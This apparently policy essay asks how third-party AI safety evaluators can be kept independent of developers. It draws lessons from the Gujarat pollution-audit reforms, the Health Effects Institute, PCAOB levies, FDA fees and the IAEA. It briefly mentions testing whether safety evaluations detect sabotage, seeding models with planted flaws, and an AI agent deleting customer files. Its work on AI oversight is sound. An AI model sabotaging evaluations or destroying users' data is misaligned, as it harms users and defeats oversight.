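- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

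Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

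Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, gives this as 28%. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants. Accurate reports put them at the most risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also affect the estimate, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations.

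Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor with a generous fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements, and repeat measurements would be less effective if factories could still hire auditors known for leniency.

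Some auditors still skewed their results. Under the new rules, 39% of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. The system may also weaken over time, for example if the people who repeat the measurements start colluding with auditors.

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks each factory's auditor, and the factory pays a fixed fee. J-PAL describes this expansion but gives no figures on whether the reports have stayed accurate.

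### Would it work with a handful of AI evaluators?

The old Gujarat system resembles AI evaluation in that the tested company chooses the tester and often pays. AI evaluation is weaker in one way, because most AI developers can decline an audit, while a factory that refused one risked closure. Even with that threat, about 30% of the Gujarat plants submitted no report in a given year.

Gujarat also had far more auditors. Between 34 and 42 firms took part each year, and there were more volunteers than the new system needed. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations specialising in safety tests of frontier AI, including government institutes, have only a few hundred full-time staff in total. If four evaluators were qualified for a particular test, drawing one by lot would stop the developer from picking the most lenient, but the developer could still offer all four consulting work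 or offer their staff jobs.

Repeat checks also deter less when each evaluator does fewer tests. In Gujarat, where each reading had a 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsified ten readings had an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that slanted all four of its reports in a year would face only a 59% chance. To raise that to 90%, an agency would have to repeat about 44% of evaluations, which would be expensive. The agency could save money by repeating only the parts of each evaluation that mattered most to its decision.

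The repeat measurement is the hardest part to copy. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, but a second AI evaluator might define deception differently or find that the developer had updated the model. The agency would need a frozen copy of the tested version and a written procedure that another team could follow. It could also include a few models with planted flaws without telling the evaluators.

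A new evaluator may need weeks to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for settings like this. An agency could choose an evaluator at random for one non-renewable term of two or three years, so the evaluator would not be trying to win a renewal, even when writing its last report.

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that changing how inspectors are chosen and paid can change what they report. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in AI, because Gujarat's auditors often invented numbers, while evaluators such as METR do real work under difficult conditions. AI evaluation therefore probably has less dishonesty to remove, and its remaining problems are more about emphasis and scope.

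### Car makers and government as joint funders

The Health Effects Institute in Boston studies how air pollution affects health, with funding from both the polluters and their regulator. In 1977 Congress required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were on bad terms, and each produced research to defend its own position. They set up the institute together in 1980.

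The EPA provides half of the Health Effects Institute's core funds, and 28 makers or sellers of vehicles and engines provide the rest, according to EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results*. Each company therefore contributes less than 2% on average, too little to gain much influence by threatening to leave. The EPA's share was $25 million for 2015–2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019), which implies a core budget of about $10 million a year.

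*Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022), a talk to the US National Academies by the institute's then president, describes its firewall. The sponsors advise on a research plan every five years, and the EPA and the main industry sponsors must agree on the members of the board. Their influence is supposed to end there. The board appoints one committee to choose studies by open competition and another to review the results, and the sponsors approve neither. The institute publishes every result, favourable or not, with the reviewers' commentary, and takes no position on what governments should do.

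The best-known test of this arrangement was the institute's reanalysis of the Six Cities study. In 1993 Harvard researchers who had followed about 8,000 adults reported that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted. The EPA relied on the study when it proposed strict limits on fine particles. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. The institute gave the data to a new team, led by Daniel Krewski in Canada, which checked the records and reran the analysis. In 2000 the team reported a difference of 28%. It also found that the effect was weaker among better-educated people.

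The car industry provided half the funding and did not welcome this result, which is good evidence that car makers could not dictate the findings. But the result suited the other main sponsor, the EPA, so it does not show what the institute would do if a finding embarrassed both. The Health Effects Institute (2025) reported on a study which found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns, while local measures against traffic jams had made little difference. This finding also supported regulation that the EPA had written.

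The reanalysis did not end the dispute either. The raw data stayed confidential, and a reanalysis by a third party persuades only people who trust that party. In 2018 the EPA's leadership proposed restricting the use of studies whose data outsiders could not inspect.

A similar institute for AI would suit questions on which developers and governments disagree, such as whether a particular safety test detects sabotage. It would be less suitable for questions that neither wants to ask, such as how reliable developers' models are when sold to armed forces. It would also have fewer companies to share the cost. If five developers paid equal shares of half the core budget, each would provide 10%, and losing two would remove a fifth of that budget.

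### A compulsory levy

Companies cannot opt out of paying a levy. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The board sets its budget, which the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve. It then divides most of the cost among listed companies according to their market value, so a company cannot lower its bill by complaining about an inspection.

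This formula would also address the concern that funding for AI oversight will disappear when AI shares fall. Because the board sets the total before dividing it among the companies, its income would stay the same if every company lost half its value. A levy set as a percentage of each company's value would then raise half as much.

The levy pays only for inspecting the auditors, whom listed companies still choose and pay. In 46% of the audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but it is still high for a profession that has had an independent inspector for two decades. If AI companies were subject to a similar system but still picked their own evaluators, the evaluators would keep much of their incentive to please them.

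The levy also did not protect the board from staff who hoped for better jobs. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential lists of the audits due for inspection. Others later leaked more, one of them while seeking work at KPMG, according to US authorities. KPMG used the lists to revise its files before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on training exams. An AI agency would face the same danger if its staff knew which models it would test next and hoped to work for the developers.

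A levy also depends on the legislature that created it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Senate removed that provision.

### Fees for drug reviews

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications. A full application now costs more than $4 million, and fees fund roughly two-thirds of the agency's human drug programme. The company pays whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it cannot take its application to a more lenient American regulator. In these respects the fee is much safer than a contract between an AI company and an evaluator it chooses.

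The fees let the FDA hire more reviewers, and approval times for ordinary new drugs roughly halved within a decade, as companies and many patients had wanted. But Congress has to renew the programme every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, including review deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data, and this kind of comparison cannot prove that haste caused the problems.

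The drug industry's bargaining position most clearly affected which work got funded. For the first ten years, the industry's fees could pay for reviewing new drugs but not for monitoring their harms once patients were taking them. An AI agency that charged for each evaluation could develop the same imbalance, with plenty of staff to approve new training runs and few to study what happened after earlier approvals. It could avoid this by putting all fees into a general budget and refusing to negotiate deadlines with the companies that pay.

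### How the atomic agency pays its inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model for a verification agency, gets its regular budget from member states' dues rather than from the nuclear plants it inspects. The budget is a little over €400 million a year, and more than a third of it goes to nuclear verification. Rich countries pay the most, with the United States alone providing about a quarter. A country's dues do not depend on what the inspectors find there.

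The agency therefore depends on governments instead of companies. From the mid-1980s to 2003, its members barely raised the regular budget beyond inflation, even as the inspectors' workload increased. Monitoring Iran's 2015 nuclear deal cost an estimated €9.2 million a year, and the agency initially relied on voluntary contributions to fund it. Such contributions tend to go to the inspections that donors care about most.

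Research for IAEA inspectors comes largely from national support programmes, run by more than 20 countries and the European Commission. These programmes develop instruments, train inspectors and lend the agency specialists known as "cost-free experts", whose governments pay their salaries. They give the IAEA technology that it could not afford to develop. But this large-scale in-kind support comes from governments with strong opinions about whom the agency should investigate.

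States also have some say over who inspects them, because their agreements with the IAEA let them object to individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The IAEA protested but could not override the decision.

An AI agency would probably rely even more on borrowed experts. The United States and China have the most experts to lend, but they are also the countries the agency would most need to inspect. A borrowed American specialist might come from OpenAI and expect to return there. The agency could pay all its technical staff itself and bar them from working for a developer for a year or two after they left. It could also refuse to use a donated testing tool until experts from a rival country had examined it. That would slow the agency down, but neither country would have to trust a tool that only the other understood.

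### Who may judge the evidence

The EU's AI law requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of AI providers and to publicly declare their interests. The UN's AI panel can keep its members' declarations private. Public declarations are especially important for the EU panel because it can formally alert the European Commission to a dangerous model, which can lead to an investigation.

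The main objection to strict independence is that it shuts out expertise. An agency that excluded everyone from AI companies might approve a monitoring method that any of those companies' engineers could get around.

IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, allows only experts without a relevant conflict of interest to join the working group that classifies a substance. Someone who has a conflict but also has essential knowledge can attend as an "invited specialist". Invited specialists can answer questions and join discussions, but they cannot chair the meeting, write the passages that interpret the cancer data, or take part in the classification.

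Such a rule could change a close decision. On the hypothetical panel of 12, the sabotage test passed by 8 votes to 4, with four of the votes in favor coming from members who had a stake in it. If those four could only advise, the vote would be 4–4 and the test would not pass, though they might still persuade a neutral colleague to vote for it. A panel chosen this way can still reach a disputed conclusion, as happened with glyphosate.

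Exactly two of the PCAOB's five board members must be, or have been, certified public accountants. They can explain the profession to the board but cannot outvote the other three members.

### The ozone treaty's industry experts

The strongest argument against excluding industry comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its technical committees included many engineers from companies that made or used those chemicals. The committees advised governments on which uses, such as refrigeration, cleaning electronics and putting out fires, could switch to alternatives.

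The treaty originally required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs, the main group of chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. As the committees reported that substitutes were arriving faster than expected, governments agreed to a near-total ban by 1996. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives these committees much of the credit. Government scientists alone would have had trouble showing that an electronics factory could clean circuit boards without CFCs, but engineers who had already done it could explain how.

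The companies on the committees had differing interests. A manufacturer that claimed to have no alternative might sit beside a competitor that sold one. Participants also learned solutions to problems their employers would soon have to solve, because the treaty had already committed governments to cuts.

The process went less smoothly for the pesticide methyl bromide. Growers argued that substitutes did not work well enough for crops such as strawberries, and few companies stood to gain by proving them wrong. American growers were still getting exemptions more than a decade after the 2005 deadline.

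Developers look more like the strawberry growers when the question is how dangerous frontier AI is. They compete, but all of them would lose if an agency set a low limit on training. On narrower technical questions, some companies would profit from contradicting others. If a developer said that monitoring its chips would make training impossibly slow, a firm that sold monitoring equipment would have good reason to prove otherwise. An agency could therefore give industry experts a large role in judging whether a safeguard is practical, but only an advisory role in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

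### A legal right of access

Different funders and panels will not help an evaluator if the developer can refuse it access. The EU's AI law comes closest to solving this. It lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. The appointed experts work for the Commission, so they do not depend on the developer to invite them back.

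The EU's code of practice for these models adds a duty to get outside evaluations, but Brundage and colleagues note that signing is voluntary and that a company is excused if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, which is a plausible excuse in such a small field. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. Requiring an audit also does not necessarily make the auditor independent. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required yearly outside audits of the largest models, but the developer would have hired the auditor.

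Researchers with a right of access can also receive poor data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a voluntary programme in which researchers waited almost two years for data from Facebook. After publishing several papers, the researchers learned that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. There was no sign that Facebook had done this on purpose, but the researchers had nothing to check the data against. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect similar trouble under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to give researchers data. They propose secure rooms like those used for census records, with an independent board deciding who may enter.

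For AI, the right would have to let evaluators draw their own samples from the developer's records. It might also need to cover experiments. The Decoder reported that METR would like investigators to be able to remove part of a model's training data and see whether the bad behaviour disappears. Retraining a large model could cost far more than the rest of the investigation, so a law would have to limit how often evaluators could request it and specify who pays.

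An international agency would also have trouble getting into countries that do not want it. The PCAOB had this problem in China, which for years did not let it fully inspect Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would expel those companies from American stock exchanges if China kept refusing, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they checked. The threat worked because the companies wanted something that the United States could withhold. In AI, the equivalent might be advanced chips or permission to sell to foreign customers, although a government that considered AI vital to its security might give up both.

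A milder sanction is to count a company's refusal to give access against it. Financial auditors who cannot get the evidence they need must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do something similar when a company withholds access without a good reason. The agency would not need to compel access, because it could refuse to approve a training run until it had seen enough.

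### Terms for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues adapt many of these ideas in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The lead auditor could not directly hold shares in the audited company, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose any they held. An audit firm could not depend heavily on one client or mix audits with consulting for the same company. People moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait before working on an audit. Lead auditors might also sign their findings by name, which has improved the quality of financial audits.

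Brundage and colleagues admit that some of these terms may be too strict for a small field. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator that tested only six developers, for equal fees, would get about 17% from each and exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest raising the threshold or having the evaluator take on other clients as well. If a long waiting period would exclude too many people, they would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. This compromise is sensible as long as the lead auditor knows enough to check their work.

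The paper lists levies, regulator-run pools, large customers and insurers as possible sources of funding. It recommends none of them because there is so little evidence, and it calls for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026. It does say that regulators and insurers deserve particular attention, insurers because they lose money if they underestimate a risk.

Insurers are a reasonable choice for ordinary losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, but a poor one for the risks that a treaty would address. An insurer cannot lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one ten times worse. Some insurers already exclude harm from AI. Two of the paper's authors also work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance, and Brundage lists the same company among AVERI's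 donors. The argument for insurers may still be right, but it needs support from people who do not sell insurance.

A levy looks more promising as a way to fund an agency, and the sums are small by the industry's standards. If a thorough yearly audit cost $5 million, auditing six developers would cost $30 million, less than 0.04% of what Anthropic raised when it listed its shares. Brundage also wants an AI version of the PCAOB that could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It would pay higher salaries than government to compete for staff, but its standards would need official approval.

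Funding the research from general taxation would completely cut its link with companies. Taxes can pay for serious work, as with the UK's AI Security Institute, which had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff when Brundage and colleagues wrote. But public research budgets are easy to cut and rarely match the industry's. Bak-Coleman and colleagues calculate that US government grants for research on misinformation totaled $267 million over four years, while Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because only part of Meta's spending went to studying the company's effects on people, but the grants have since shrunk or disappeared.

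### Which safeguard blocks which influence?

The costs for AI in this table are rough estimates based on the figures above and on Brundage and colleagues' price of $300,000–600,000 for a basic audit.

| Safeguard | Influence it blocks | Likely cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment at a fixed fee | Choosing a lenient evaluator; hope of the next contract | Little beyond the audit itself | Job offers, consulting work, control of access |
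| Repeat tests by another team | Careless or slanted results | Up to a second audit each time | Mistakes that both teams share |
| Joint fund with separate committees | Sponsors picking studies or burying results | About $10 million a year at the Health Effects Institute | Questions that no sponsor wants to ask |
| Compulsory levy | Threats to withhold money; falls in share prices | About $30 million a year for six developers | Pressure from governments; staff who want to work for a developer |
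| Advisers who cannot vote | Experts approving their own methods | Some lost expertise | Persuasion; ties that nobody has declared |
| Waiting period between jobs | Hope of a job with the tested company | Higher pay; fewer candidates | Friendships; shares that people already own |
| Legal right of access | Threats to shut an evaluator out; hand-picked records | Secure facilities, lawyers, staff time | Faulty data; disputes over what to publish |

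Several of these safeguards are of little use alone. Without a legal right of access, a developer could refuse the evaluator drawn by lot, and a levy would pay for tests that nobody could carry out. A right of access would achieve less if the developer still chose who used it. An agency that could afford only a few safeguards should therefore start with access, a levy and random assignment, and add repeat tests for the results its decisions depend on most. Waiting periods and voting rules cost little enough to adopt at the same time, though the agency might have to relax the waiting periods in its first years to find enough staff.

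Random assignment makes evaluators more honest about the tests they run, but others still choose which research questions those tests address. The agency could reserve part of the levy, perhaps a fifth, for questions that neither developers nor the large philanthropies had offered to fund. If the levy raised $30 million a year, that share would be $6 million, enough for at least ten basic audits.

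Nearly all of these safeguards were designed to protect a public body from companies. They would do less to protect an international agency from the governments that pay its dues, lend it experts and approve its inspectors. The American and Chinese vetoes in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, for example, would extend to the choice of evaluators. The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing on a list of evaluators before either knew which models would come under suspicion, then choosing from the list by lottery for each inspection.
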